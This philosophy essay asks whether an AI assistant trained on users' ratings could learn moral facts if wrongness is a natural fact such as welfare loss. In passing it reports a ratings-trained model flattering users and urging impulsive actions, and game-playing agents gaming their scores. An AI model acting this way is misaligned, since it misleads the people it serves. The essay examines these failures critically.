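# Whether learning from signs of welfare can track moral facts, if moral facts are natural facts

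## The question and the ideas it rests on

Moral naturalism is the view that there are moral facts, that they do not depend on anyone's attitudes, and that they are natural facts, open to broadly scientific study. Some naturalists also say which natural facts they are. On one simple version, being wrong is the same thing as reducing welfare, where welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. If that is right, a person or machine that learns from people's feelings, choices and approval which acts reduce welfare might be learning about wrongness itself.

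Suppose a company runs a chat assistant that gives advice about jobs, health and relationships. After each conversation, the user rates how much the advice helped, and the company trains the assistant to give more answers that earn high ratings. Nobody writes a moral rule into it. An enthusiast says the assistant is still learning right and wrong, because bad advice leaves people worse off and the ratings show which advice was bad.

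Companies train assistants partly in this way. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the developers give a language model a prompt, score its responses with a set of reward signals, and update the model to make higher-scoring responses more likely. In April 2025 the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. The company's early assessment was that several changes had together caused this behavior, and that the thumbs data had probably amplified it because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

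### The argument in four steps

The enthusiast's remark compresses an argument:

1. Wrongness is the reduction of welfare.
2. The signal (here, users' ratings) varies with welfare.
3. The learner comes to represent or pursue what the signal varies with.
4. So the learner tracks wrongness.

Roughly, a belief or value tracks a fact if it would have been different had the fact been different. Step 1 is a claim in metaethics, the study of what moral facts are, if there are any. It is also a claim in ordinary ethics, because it implies which acts are wrong. Step 2 is a claim about measurement, which a psychologist could test without holding any view about morality. Step 3 is a claim about learning, and evidence for it would come from studying the trained system. Any of the three claims could be false even if the other two are true.

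If only the identity in step 1 is false, the ratings still measure welfare perfectly and the assistant has learned exactly what they measure. It then knows a lot about welfare, which is valuable, but may know nothing about wrongness. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) considers a more extreme case, an AI whose builders assumed that it could discover moral facts and use them to resolve conflicts between human values. If there are no moral facts, or nobody can know them, the AI either finds nothing to guide it or mistakes arbitrary moral propositions for facts. It might still behave acceptably by chance, but according to the paper, the design is riskier than one built without that assumption. The problem would be somewhat less serious for an assistant that learns about welfare, because it would still be estimating something real.

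A trial by the UK AI Security Institute shows how a plausible sign of welfare can fail to track it. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to talk with OpenAI's GPT-4o for twenty minutes, either about a problem with health, career or relationships or, in the control group, about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the advice group said they had followed the advice, against 59.5% of the control group. But the groups' well-being, as measured by questionnaires, did not differ by then, and the advice group had been slightly worse off immediately after the conversation. A developer who treated following the model's advice as a sign of benefit would have wrongly ranked the personal advice above the chat about hobbies.

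The ratings in the same trial are harder to interpret. The two groups gave similar answers when asked whether the advice they followed had made them feel better, which fits the well-being scores. Within each group, people who reported following the advice rated it about a point higher on a five-point scale and also reported larger gains in well-being. Luettgau and colleagues warn that this is only a correlation, and that some people may tend to report both following advice and feeling better, perhaps because they think the study expects it. So the ratings and the questionnaires could agree even if neither was a good guide to how people's lives were going.

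Step 3 can fail even when the signal is flawless. Suppose the advice that helped in the training conversations was nearly always given in a calm, unhurried tone. An assistant could earn its ratings by learning the tone, and would keep using it with someone who needed to be told to call an ambulance. A better-known kind of failure belongs to step 2. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, mentions game-playing systems that circle endlessly to collect points without playing the game as intended. Those systems learned what their designers scored, so the fault was in the score. Step 3 is also loosely worded, because a rating varies with the user's welfare but also with mood and flattery, and the argument so far gives no reason to expect the learner to track welfare rather than the others.

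Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise a reward, which people often compare to pleasure. This comparison makes the argument attractive but shouldn't count in its favour. Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), quotes a standard textbook that makes the comparison, and suggests that such systems will be easier to align with moral theories that also tell agents to maximise something over time. He may be right about the engineering, but the ease of building a theory into a system isn't evidence that the theory is true. The assistant's reward is also just a number in its training, whereas the welfare in step 1 belongs to people.

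### Moral naturalism and its rivals

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006, revised 2024) defines moral naturalism as the view that moral facts are "stance-independent, natural facts". A fact is stance-independent if it does not depend on any agent's beliefs or attitudes. "Natural" usually means the sort of thing that scientific methods tell us about, though the entry says that philosophers agree on little beyond that and calls the matter "a bit of a muddle". The basic case for moral naturalism is that everything that exists is natural and that there are stance-independent moral facts. Many philosophers accept each claim, and anyone who accepts both is a moral naturalist.

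Naturalism may also make moral knowledge easier to explain. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism*, Michael Ridge separates the question of how we know that a property is a moral one from the question of how we learn anything else about it. If rightness is, say, the promotion of happiness, then we can learn by observation what promotes happiness, but how we discovered that this property was the moral one may remain puzzling. The assistant's ratings are at best evidence about which advice reduces welfare, not evidence that wrongness is the reduction of welfare, so step 1 of the argument needs separate support.

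Naturalism doesn't supply an identity claim either, meaning a claim that a moral property and a particular natural property are one and the same. A naturalist can hold that wrongness is a natural property and that "wrongness" is our only word for it, so no phrase such as "the reduction of welfare" captures it. Nicholas Sturgeon, one of the philosophers known as Cornell realists, defended a view of this kind about goodness. Naturalists who do make identity claims disagree about which natural property to name.

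Non-naturalists agree that there are moral facts but hold that they are a further kind of fact, neither natural nor supernatural. (Supernaturalists, the remaining realists, typically take moral facts to be facts about God.) A non-naturalist can accept that morality and welfare go together. As Ridge points out, one can grant that all pleasant things are necessarily good and deny only that being good *is* being pleasant. Two properties are coextensive when exactly the same things have both. Every triangle has three angles and three sides, for example, but philosophers dispute whether being three-angled and being three-sided are one property or two. Similarly, a non-naturalist could hold that all and only the acts that reduce welfare are wrong. The assistant could then sort acts perfectly even though step 1, read as an identity claim, was false.

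Other philosophers deny that there are any attitude-independent moral facts. Error theorists think that people who make moral claims are trying to describe such facts and failing, because there are none. Expressivists think that someone who calls an act wrong is expressing an attitude rather than describing the act. Relativists and constructivists accept that there are moral facts but think they depend on what people, or suitably idealised people, think or want. On some relativist views, users' approval would help make acts right as well as being evidence about their effects. The four-step argument differs because it treats approval only as a sign.

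In a 2020 survey that Dung reports, about 65% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism and about 26% towards anti-realism. The realists include non-naturalists, so support for anything like step 1 is lower.

### Two ways for an identity to hold

"Bachelors are unmarried men" is true because of what the words mean, and anyone who understands it can see that it is true. Philosophers call such a truth analytic. "Water is H2O" is a synthetic identity, in which two terms with different meanings refer to the same thing. Chemists had to discover it, because reflecting on the word "water" could not have revealed it. People used the word competently for centuries without suspecting that water was H2O.

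Some moral naturalists are analytic and others are synthetic. An analytic naturalist might say that "good" means "pleasurable". On an analytic reading of step 1, "wrong" means "reduces welfare", so anyone who agreed that an act reduced welfare but still wondered whether it was wrong would be confused about the word. That is hard to believe, as G. E. Moore emphasized in 1903. A synthetic naturalist can accept that the person understands the word and still wonders, just as a chemistry student can ask whether H2O is really water without misusing English.

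The synthetic reading suits the assistant's case and is the one that makes the four steps worth taking seriously. A villager in 1700 who could tell which wells held water could thereby tell which held H2O, without knowing any chemistry. If wrongness is the reduction of welfare in the way that water is H2O, then a learner might respond to wrongness without having the word or the concept. However, chemists had experiments to support the claim that water is H2O, and it is much less clear what would support the claim that wrongness is the reduction of welfare.

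### Welfare, and what stands in for it

Roger Crisp, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, describes well-being as how well a person's life is going for that person. Welfare in this sense can be negative, as it is in a life of agony. Theories of what welfare consists in usually fall into three groups, a division Derek Parfit set out in 1984. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* calls this division standard but argues for a broader one.

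- **Hedonism.** Welfare is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Its best-known difficulty is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you any pleasant experiences you liked for the rest of your life, none of them of real events, and which many people would refuse.
- **Desire theories.** Welfare is getting what you want, whether or not you feel anything when you get it. Parfit imagined a harmless, free drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning. Taking it would satisfy a great many desires, and it is hard to see what good that would do you.
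- **Objective list theories.** Certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people even if they neither enjoy them nor want them. Critics find this élitist.

What a signal would have to measure depends on which theory is true. Nobody observes a whole life going well, so researchers and companies use a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what they care about. Crisp traces the dominance of desire theories to the difficulty of measuring pleasure, which is inside people's heads. Economists instead came to treat welfare as the satisfaction of preferences, which choices could reveal. Psychologists who study happiness more often ask people how contented they are. Suppose a student asks the assistant whether to abandon a difficult degree, hears that she should, feels enormous relief and gives the answer top marks that evening. That rating is all the company has, but a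 hedonist would want to know about the pleasures and pains of the years that follow, a desire theorist about how much she wanted the degree, and a list theorist about, among other things, the knowledge she has given up.

Step 1 makes wrongness natural only if welfare is natural, which is open to doubt because "welfare" is also an evaluative word. Welfare seems to be natural if it is pleasure or satisfied desire. If it is a list of goods that includes friendship, then whether someone has friends is an ordinary matter of fact, but the claim that friendship is good for her looks more like a value judgement. Crisp thinks that only reflective judgement can settle what goes on the list, and adds that hedonism and desire theories rest on reflective judgement too.

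A theory of welfare does not by itself determine which acts are wrong. Someone can think that only welfare ultimately matters and still care how it is distributed, giving priority to people who are badly off. Such a person might approve of an act that lowered total welfare slightly to help the badly off, and would reject step 1 if it meant that any act that lowers the total is wrong.

### Knowing what is wrong and being moved by it

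The conclusion in step 4 is that the learner tracks wrongness, which does not imply that the learner will avoid doing wrong. A skilled torturer recognizes pain accurately and uses that knowledge to cause more of it. If step 1 is true, his beliefs about which of his acts hurt most track something morally important, but they do not make him a better person.

People who write about AI sometimes conflate the two. *Against Coercion* (2026) holds that if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, it will align itself with the objective values whatever its designers want. Häggström, in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), lists what this conclusion requires besides realism: any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn the moral truth, and any such agent that knows the truth must be compelled to act on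 it. Metaethicists are split almost evenly over internalism, the view that moral judgement carries motivation with it. In the survey that Dung reports, about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, and about 45% accepted or leaned towards its denial.

Dung argues that even strong internalism would not make a clever machine safe. Internalism, as he reads it, is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Internalists already have to deal with amoralists, people who can discuss ethics expertly but have no motivation to act on it, and they usually say that such people are not making genuine moral judgements. They could say the same of a superintelligence that declares killing wrong and then kills everyone, but reclassifying its judgements would not change its behaviour.

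Step 3 is worded "represent or pursue", so a learner could satisfy it by pursuing welfare. Such a learner would have a motive, and if step 1 is true, it would in fact be avoiding wrongness. But it need not avoid the acts *because* they are wrong, any more than the villager looking for water was looking for H2O. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) seeks criteria for when a reinforcement-learning agent's behaviour counts as moral, and a learner's motives might well matter there. The four-step argument requires only that what the learner represents or values varies with the moral facts.

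## The natural properties that wrongness might be

Reducing welfare is only one candidate for what wrongness is. Naturalists have also proposed pleasure, a cluster of human goods, flourishing and social cooperation, though mostly as accounts of goodness rather than wrongness. Some decline to describe the property at all. Which property it is matters a lot for the assistant, because one user's rating can be decent evidence of pleasure but almost no evidence of how well a society cooperates.

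### Pleasure, or a cluster of goods

The simplest proposal is that goodness is pleasure. Philosophers call this the hedonic reduction and mostly use it as a toy example, but Sinhababu defends it in *Pleasure is goodness; morality is universal*. By pleasure he means any experience that feels good, from a taste to an emotion. People learn that they are feeling pleasure through introspection, by attending to their own experience. In *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, he argues that introspection is a reliable source of beliefs about experience, including the belief that pleasure is good.

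If he is right, a welfare signal is evidence of goodness to the extent that it is evidence of how people feel. A user who reports relief at the end of a conversation is about as well placed as anyone to know that she feels it. But her report covers one person at one moment, and how good the advice's effects are would depend on the pleasure and displeasure of everyone affected, including people who never use the assistant.

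Noticing that relief feels good is also a much smaller step than concluding that it is *morally* good. Sinhababu supports the larger step with a separate argument. He proposes that good things are those that should please every possible being with moral feelings. In his view, feelings such as hope represent the world, much as sensations do, so what should please us is whatever makes our pleasure accurate. A feeling is accurate about what resembles it, as a good portrait looks like its sitter. Hope is pleasant, so pleasure is what makes everyone's hope accurate.

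The premise about resemblance looks like the weak one, because many accurate representations don't resemble what they represent. For example, the number on a thermometer can accurately represent a patient's temperature without resembling it. Sinhababu replies that no other naturalistic standard would make everyone's pleasure accurate about one unified thing, but this should persuade only readers who already expect there to be such a thing.

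Carlsmith attacks a related argument, that we can be confident pleasure is valuable because we are directly acquainted with it. If the value of pleasure is something over and above the feeling, as a non-naturalist would say, then acquaintance with the feeling does not give anyone access to the value. Sinhababu can consistently reply that, on his view, the value is nothing over and above the feeling. But then introspection reveals goodness only if pleasure and goodness are identical, so further introspection won't persuade someone who doubts that they are.

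Richard Boyd, another Cornell realist, proposed a more complicated property. In *How to Be a Moral Realist*, Boyd (1988) begins with the things that satisfy important human needs, including medical needs and psychological or social ones such as friendship, cooperation and control over one's own life. He argues that in many circumstances these goods support one another, at least in moderation, and that mechanisms such as mutual respect, democracy and access to education help hold them together. He calls such a cluster homeostatic, a word biologists use for the way a body keeps its temperature steady. On his account, moral goodness is the cluster plus the mechanisms, and an act is good to the extent that it tends to bring about the goods or keep the mechanisms working.

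Boyd compares goodness to health. We infer that a person is healthy from signs, rather than seeing it directly as we see that a tomato is red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral naturalism gives as examples rosy cheeks and a spring in the step, which health usually causes, though a sick person can have both and a healthy person neither. Doctors rely on many such signs and on what they know about the causes of health. Medical theory can settle some doubtful cases, often in ways that seem wrong at first. Others stay doubtful even when all the facts are known, and a definition precise enough to settle them would be artificial. Boyd expects goodness to be vague in the same way. If he is right, a score that ranked every act against every other would be more precise than the property it measured.

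Comparing goodness to health makes the case that goodness is real look a little stronger than it is. *Of Goodness and Healthiness* points out that nothing can be alive without some degree of health, which makes it hard to doubt that health is real. But people and governments can last a long time with very little goodness.

Boyd holds that we discover whether something is good, in his sense, by observation, in which he includes introspection and sympathy with other people. Some of these observations depended on historical experiments. For example, nobody could learn how democracy affects the other human goods until some democracies existed.

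The assistant's ratings would then be evidence about one or two goods in the cluster, and their value as evidence of goodness would depend on how strongly the goods in the cluster reinforce one another. If they reinforce one another strongly, someone who is doing well in one respect is probably doing well in others, so ratings that track one good are also evidence about the rest. But the assistant could weaken this connection. A lonely man might find it easier to confide in the assistant than to call his friends, and his ratings might rise while his friendships lapse. Boyd acknowledges that his account rests on optimistic empirical claims about human potential. If human goods mostly competed with one another, there would be no homeostatic cluster for "good" to name.

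### Flourishing and cooperation

Neo-Aristotelians deny that goodness is a single property. A good tennis player can be a bad father, because what "good" requires depends on the kind of thing being judged. A flourishing oak has deep, sturdy roots, and a flourishing wolf hunts with its pack. Rosalind Hursthouse's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes as the most influential, gives human life four ends: survival, reproduction, the good functioning of the group, and characteristic enjoyment with freedom from pain. Human beings characteristically pursue these ends by reasoning about what to do, so a good person pursues them in accordance with reason. Good acts are those that such a person would do.

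A signal based on users' feelings bears most directly on just one of Hursthouse's ends, enjoyment and freedom from pain. Surveys of how people actually live would not reliably cover the others, because a claim about the human way of life can be true even if most people don't fit it. For example, "Humans have 32 teeth" is true in the relevant sense even though most humans have fewer.

Surveys would also find a lot of behaviour that nobody wants to call good, such as fighting ideological wars, which is quite characteristic of human beings. Neo-Aristotelians usually respond that such wars are unreasonable and so have no place in a life governed by good practical reasoning. But then we must know what good practical reasoning recommends before we can tell whether a person is flourishing, and that is very close to knowing what is right. John McDowell accepts something like this consequence and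 denies that human nature, in the sense that matters for ethics, is a subject for scientific investigation. Bloomfield (2023), in *Function, Fitness, Flourishing*, observes that most defenders of naturalistic moral realism since Moore have also avoided drawing direct links between biology and morality, with Boyd among the exceptions. On McDowell's version, flourishing may still be natural in some sense, but someone who lacked ethical judgement could not detect it with any instrument.

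According to David Copp's *Is Society-Centered Moral Theory a Contemporary Version of Natural Law Theory?*, the point of morality is to enable groups of people who must live together to get along, cope with their common difficulties and cooperate, so that they can meet their needs and flourish. Some moral codes would serve this purpose better than others if people generally lived by them. A code is justified for a society if the society would be rational to choose it over any other, and an act such as theft is wrong, very roughly, if the justified code prohibits it.

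Unlike the accounts of goodness, Copp's account applies to wrongness directly. Suppose users give high marks whenever the assistant helps them get out of an awkward commitment. Those marks show that the users are pleased. On Copp's account, the relevant question is how a society would fare if its code let everybody drop commitments so easily. Answering it would require comparing whole societies, or the same society over many years. Welfare data would still be relevant, because meeting needs and living well are part of what a code is for. But the data would have to describe life under a rule, which a rating of one conversation doesn't do.

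Whether Copp's property is natural depends partly on whether "rational", which sounds like an evaluative word, has a naturalistic account. In *Does Moral Theory Need the Concept of Society?*, Copp also calls his theory a relativistic version of moral naturalism, although he argues that it still allows some things to be simply wrong. If societies in different circumstances would be rational to choose different codes, evidence that the assistant gathered in one society might mislead it in another.

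### Properties that nobody has yet described

Frank Jackson proposes that we can identify a moral property by its role before we know what plays that role. People identified water this way, as the clear stuff that falls as rain and fills the lakes, long before anyone knew it was H2O.

Jackson and Pettit (2023), in *Moral Functionalism*, take the role of moral terms from "folk morality", the body of moral belief and practice that ordinary people share. It has three parts. Input clauses connect non-moral descriptions with moral ones, as in "inflicting suffering is bad". Internal role clauses connect moral terms with each other; a disputed example is that one ought always to do what is best. Output clauses connect moral beliefs with behaviour, such as the tendency of people who think they ought to give up meat to become vegetarians. Now join all the clauses into one very long sentence, and replace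 each moral word with a variable. Call the result $T(x_1, \dots, x_n)$, and let $x_i$ be the variable that replaced "rightness". Then

$$y \text{ is right} \iff \exists x_1 \dots \exists x_n \, [\, y \text{ has } x_i \text{ and } T(x_1, \dots, x_n) \,]$$

In words, an act is right if it has whatever property plays the role that folk morality gives to rightness. The right-hand side of the formula contains no moral vocabulary. Wrongness is defined the same way, using its own variable.

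The folk morality that counts is the mature one that people would reach after removing the inconsistencies in their views and arguing through their disagreements. Jackson and Pettit's example is utilitarianism, the theory that one ought always to do what produces the most welfare overall. Its defenders would have to convince us, after careful thought, that it is sometimes right to punish an innocent person, that we must do what is best however much we have to sacrifice, and that the belief that an act maximises happiness motivates people in the way a moral belief should. Jackson and Pettit think that defenders who did all this would have nothing left to prove.

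If utilitarians won the argument, a measure of everyone's welfare would be evidence of rightness itself. If followers of Kant won, the same measure would still help to show whether an act had inflicted suffering, but an act might be wrong for reasons that no welfare score reflects. The developer can't tell in advance which kind of evidence she has. Jackson and Pettit add that experiments could establish how popular utilitarianism is but not whether it is true, so polling users about ethics wouldn't settle the matter either.

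The word "mature" causes a problem here, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains. If mature folk morality is whatever people end up believing, it is unclear why anyone should defer to it, because those beliefs might be terrible. If it is what people would believe after *good* deliberation, the definition again relies on a normative term. Jackson also concedes that people might never converge, and that his method would then lead to relativism.

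Sturgeon's naturalism gives a developer even less to work with. Critics sometimes ask naturalists which natural property goodness is, and Sturgeon replies that it is goodness. This reply is coherent, even if it sounds evasive, because a natural property need not have a second name in non-moral vocabulary.

Such a property can still have causes and effects through which we can learn about it. Sturgeon argued, for example, that Hitler's evil helps to explain both what Hitler did and why we condemn him. But the theory provides no formula for deriving a proxy. On the hedonic reduction, a developer at least knows that she should try to measure pleasure. On Sturgeon's view, she would have to pick a promising measure, perhaps reported well-being, and check it against cases where she already trusted her moral judgement. People tested early thermometers in a similar way, against what felt hot or cold,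 before anyone had a good theory of heat. The method may work, but any prejudice in those judgements would pass into the proxy.

### From goodness to wrongness

Even if naturalists agreed that goodness is welfare, and someone could measure welfare perfectly, it wouldn't follow that anyone knew which acts are wrong.

Sinhababu identifies goodness with pleasure but defines wrongness separately from goodness. Good events are those that should please everyone, and wrong actions are those that should *displease* everyone, with the kind of displeasure found in anger and guilt. He leaves open the conceptual possibility that some actions are wrong however good their consequences. Boyd says that obligation and justice are derivative notions on a consequentialist view like his, and that he will not examine them. That omission was reasonable in an essay meant only to show that moral realism is defensible,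 but the four-step argument depends on the derivation he skipped.

In an invented case, a trustee looks after an empty flat for two cousins, Ana and Ben. She can do nothing, rent out the flat and divide the income between them (option X), or let Ana live there, causing some wear that lowers the value of Ben's share (option Y). The figures give each cousin's welfare, measured without error.

| Option | Ana | Ben | Total |
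|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| X: let the flat | 12 | 11 | 23 |
| Y: Ana moves in | 18 | 9 | 27 |

If "wrong" means "lowers someone's welfare compared with doing nothing", then Y is wrong because Ben drops from 10 to 9, while doing nothing and X are both permissible. If "wrong" means "yields less total welfare than an available alternative", then doing nothing and X are both wrong, and Y is permissible. The two definitions disagree about every row of the table, but someone who says that wrongness is the reduction of welfare could reasonably mean either.

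Part of the trouble is that "lowers" needs a baseline. Doing nothing is a natural choice but not the only one. Suppose each cousin's welfare was 8 before they inherited the flat. If that is the baseline, none of the options lowers anyone's welfare, so none is wrong. If the baseline is instead the best outcome each cousin could have had, which is 18 for Ana and 11 for Ben, every option leaves at least one of them below it, so whatever the trustee does is wrong. Measuring the cousins' welfare more accurately would not help to choose between these baselines.

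A definition in terms of totals doesn't need a baseline, since it compares the options only with each other, but it does need a rule for combining the figures. Y comes out best if we simply add them, and also if we add their square roots, which gives extra weight to gains for the worse off (the sums are about 6.32 for doing nothing, 6.78 for X and 7.24 for Y). A trustee who cared only about whichever cousin ended up worse off would choose X, because its lowest figure is 11, against 10 for doing nothing and 9 for Y. So giving priority to the worse off changes which option is best only if the priority is strong enough.

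Addition also assumes that a point represents the same amount of welfare for Ana and Ben. If one of Ben's points represented as much welfare as five of Ana's, the totals in Ana's units would be 60, 67 and 63, and X would have the highest total. (X overtakes Y once one of Ben's points represents more welfare than three of Ana's.) Star ratings from two strangers don't include a conversion rate. The rule against lowering anyone's welfare does better here, because we can apply it knowing only whether each person's welfare goes up or down.

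A company can settle these questions without noticing. If it trains an assistant to raise average welfare across a fixed group of people, it has in effect chosen simple addition with equal weights, even though the welfare data gave no reason to prefer that rule to the others. The assistant will then favour Y.

Even an agreed ranking from best to worst would not fix which acts are wrong. Jackson and Pettit discuss one objection to utilitarianism on which people are sometimes permitted to do less than the best when the best is very demanding. Suppose the trustee could carry out Y only by paying for a new roof with her own savings. Someone could grant that Y is the best option and still deny that she does wrong by letting the flat instead. As Jackson and Pettit note, people who raise this objection can readily agree that doing what is best is always *permissible*. They deny that it is always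 required, and the four-step argument needs an answer on that point.

Some naturalists would derive wrongness from the agent's psychology rather than from outcomes. Brogaard and Slote (2022), in *Against and For Ethical Naturalism*, propose that an act is wrong just when it shows that the agent lacks empathy, and they regard this as a natural property. Imagine two trustees who both choose Y, one after worrying for weeks about its effect on Ben, and the other because she never thought about him. The cousins' welfare is 18 and 9 in both cases, but on this account it may be that only the thoughtless trustee acted wrongly.

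## When tracking a natural fact is tracking a moral fact

Suppose that wrongness is some natural property, and call it $N$. A learner that tracks $N$ then tracks wrongness, whatever name it uses for it:

1. Wrongness is $N$.
2. The learner's belief varies with $N$.
3. So the learner's belief varies with wrongness.

This inference is valid because varying with a thing is a relation to the thing itself, whatever it is called. For the same reason, the villager who could find water could find H2O. Sinclair, in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*, adds that a belief of this kind can be justified. His example is Jo, who believes that the water in the pipes has frozen because the H2O in them has frozen.

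Names matter when we report what Jo believes, since it doesn't follow from her beliefs about water that she believes anything about H2O. The four-step argument requires only that a learner track a property, but it must be exactly the right property. In the cousins' case, if wrongness were lowering anyone's welfare, a learner whose verdicts followed total welfare would miss a wrong.

### What the identity adds to a correlation

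The identity between welfare loss and wrongness matters because two things can each correlate with a third without correlating with each other. Bad ratings go together with welfare loss, but if welfare loss merely goes together with wrongness most of the time, bad ratings might not go together with wrongness.

Suppose for simplicity that wrongness comes in degrees, and that each piece of advice has three scores: $S$ for how badly users rate it, $L$ for how much welfare it costs, and $W$ for how wrong it was to give it. Write $\rho_{SL}$ for the correlation between $S$ and $L$, and so on. The first two correlations limit the third:

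$$\rho_{SL}\,\rho_{LW} - \sqrt{(1-\rho_{SL}^2)(1-\rho_{LW}^2)} \;\le\; \rho_{SW} \;\le\; \rho_{SL}\,\rho_{LW} + \sqrt{(1-\rho_{SL}^2)(1-\rho_{LW}^2)}$$

If both known correlations are 0.8, their product is 0.64 and the square root is 0.36, so the correlation between ratings and wrongness can be anywhere from 0.28 to 1. If welfare loss *is* wrongness, then $\rho_{LW} = 1$, the square root is zero, and the correlation between ratings and wrongness is exactly 0.8.

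To see where the range comes from, rescale every score to have mean 0 and variance 1, and split $S$ and $W$ into a part that goes with welfare loss and a remainder:

$$S = 0.8L + 0.6E, \qquad W = 0.8L + 0.6F$$

Here $E$ and $F$ also have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with $L$. The correlation between $S$ and $W$ is 0.64 plus 0.36 times the correlation between $E$ and $F$, so it depends on whether the other things that lower ratings are related to the other things that make advice wrong. Suppose that lying is wrong even when it does no harm. If users mark down harmless lies, $E$ and $F$ tend to rise together, and the correlation between $S$ and $W$ rises above the product, 0.64. If users reward flattering lies, $E$ and $F$ move in opposite directions and the correlation falls towards 0.28.

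With the ratings' correlation with welfare loss fixed at 0.8, the range depends on how closely welfare loss follows wrongness:

| Welfare loss with wrongness | Ratings with wrongness |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.00 to 0.96 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 to 1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.57 to 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.80 |

The identity fixes the last correlation at 0.80 but doesn't necessarily raise it, since some of the upper limits are well above 0.80. A correlation of 0.95 between welfare loss and wrongness already narrows the range of possible values considerably, and a perfect correlation fixes the value just as the identity does. For this purpose, then, it makes no difference whether the two properties are identical or only coextensive.

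A developer could estimate how well ratings track welfare by comparing them with better measures of welfare. Estimating the correlation between welfare loss and wrongness seems much harder, because she would need scores for wrongness that she hadn't derived from welfare. She could ask people for their moral judgements, but then she would need to know how well those judgements track wrongness.

### When things might have been different

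A correlation describes a set of cases, but knowledge seems to depend partly on what would have happened in other cases. Robert Nozick proposed that, for knowledge, a belief must be *sensitive*, meaning that one would not have held it if it had been false. Other philosophers instead require it to be *safe*, meaning that one could not easily have been wrong.

Suppose that in all the training conversations, advice to double a dose of painkillers did harm, and the assistant learned to condemn any such advice. Its verdicts correlate perfectly with harm. Suppose it then condemns this advice for a patient whom the double dose would hurt. Its verdict is insensitive, because it would still have condemned the advice if a rare quirk of metabolism had made the dose harmless for her. The verdict may still be safe if such quirks are so rare that the assistant could not easily have met one.

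If wrongness is the reduction of welfare, then "had the advice not been wrong" and "had the advice not reduced welfare" describe the same circumstances, so the assistant's verdicts are as sensitive and as safe about wrongness as they are about welfare. The verdict on the painkillers is insensitive to welfare, so it is also insensitive to wrongness.

Sinclair applies the sensitivity test to his judgement that Jones is wrong to torture someone, which he makes partly because the torture causes unwanted agony. If Jones's act had not been wrong, it would not have caused unwanted agony, and Sinclair would not have condemned it. He points out that this reasoning works even if wrongness merely *supervenes* on such natural features, meaning that two acts can't differ in wrongness without differing in some natural respect. Many non-naturalists accept supervenience, so they can claim sensitivity too.

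Neither test helps much with the identity claim itself. If wrongness is the reduction of welfare in the way that water is H2O, there is no possible case where the claim is false, and so none in which to check whether a believer would have noticed. For the same reason, a belief in the claim can't turn out false, even if someone chose it by tossing a coin.

A case by Dustin Crummett, which Cutter discusses in *From Moral Realism to Axiarchism*, suggests that a belief can be undermined even if it could not easily have been false. In the case, all goblins have a strong intuition that a necessarily existing judge rewards and punishes everyone after death. They also know that the judge did not cause this intuition, which they evolved because goblins are mischievous and won't cooperate unless they expect to be judged. If they are right that the judge exists necessarily, their belief could not easily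 have been false. But knowing where it came from still seems to undermine it, because the judge does not help explain why anyone believes in him.

### Whether wrongness explains anything

Gilbert Harman raised a similar worry about moral beliefs in 1977. Suppose a nurse sees a colleague slap a confused patient and immediately judges that this was wrong. We can explain her judgement by the slap, the patient's cry and the nurse's feelings and upbringing. Saying that the slap really was wrong seems to add nothing to the explanation. Her belief that another patient has a fever is different, because the fever helps explain the thermometer reading she relied on. Harman's challenge is that psychological attitudes, rather than moral facts, explain our moral beliefs, so it is unclear why we should think those beliefs respond to moral facts.

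Sturgeon replies to this challenge by claiming that Hitler's evil helps explain why we condemn him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Sturgeon takes the evil to be a natural feature of Hitler's character. If Hitler had lacked it, he would have acted differently, and we would have judged him differently. On this view, Harman is right that natural facts explain moral beliefs but overlooks that some of those facts are moral facts.

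The reply also applies to the case of the nurse. If the slap was wrong because it hurt the patient for no good reason, and being wrong is the same thing as having some such property, then any explanation in terms of the pointless hurt is also an explanation in terms of the wrongness. Similarly, explaining Jo's frozen pipes in terms of H2O doesn't compete with explaining them in terms of water.

But someone could defend almost any belief this way. Suppose villagers call a woman a witch whenever she is old, lives alone and quarrels with her neighbours. Their accusations reliably track a natural property, and a "witch naturalist" could claim that being a witch just is having that property. Yet the women would not be witches. Sturgeon's reply therefore shows that moral facts, if natural, can explain moral beliefs, but it can't show that the property the nurse's judgement tracks is wrongness.

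Non-naturalists can't use the reply. For this reason, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes, many people who raise challenges like Harman's now direct them only at non-naturalism.

### Evolution as a precedent

Human beings may be an example of learning from a proxy. Natural selection kept tendencies that led to more surviving offspring, and people ended up with moral beliefs even though nobody wrote moral rules into their ancestors. A *debunking argument* holds that a belief is unjustified because what produced it was not responsive to its truth, and the evolutionary version makes this claim about moral beliefs.

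Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, begins with judgements that people accept in very different cultures, for example that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that we have reason to help those who have helped us. We would expect people to share such judgements if selection had shaped our values. She thinks that selection did so indirectly. Chimpanzees seem to feel some pull to help those who have helped them, and she suggests that our ancestors inherited similar tendencies, which later influenced their considered judgements. If we had evolved more like lions, males might often feel that they should kill another male's offspring, and our considered moral judgements would be very different too. Street admits that this evolutionary account is speculative, and her conclusions are conditional on its being roughly right.

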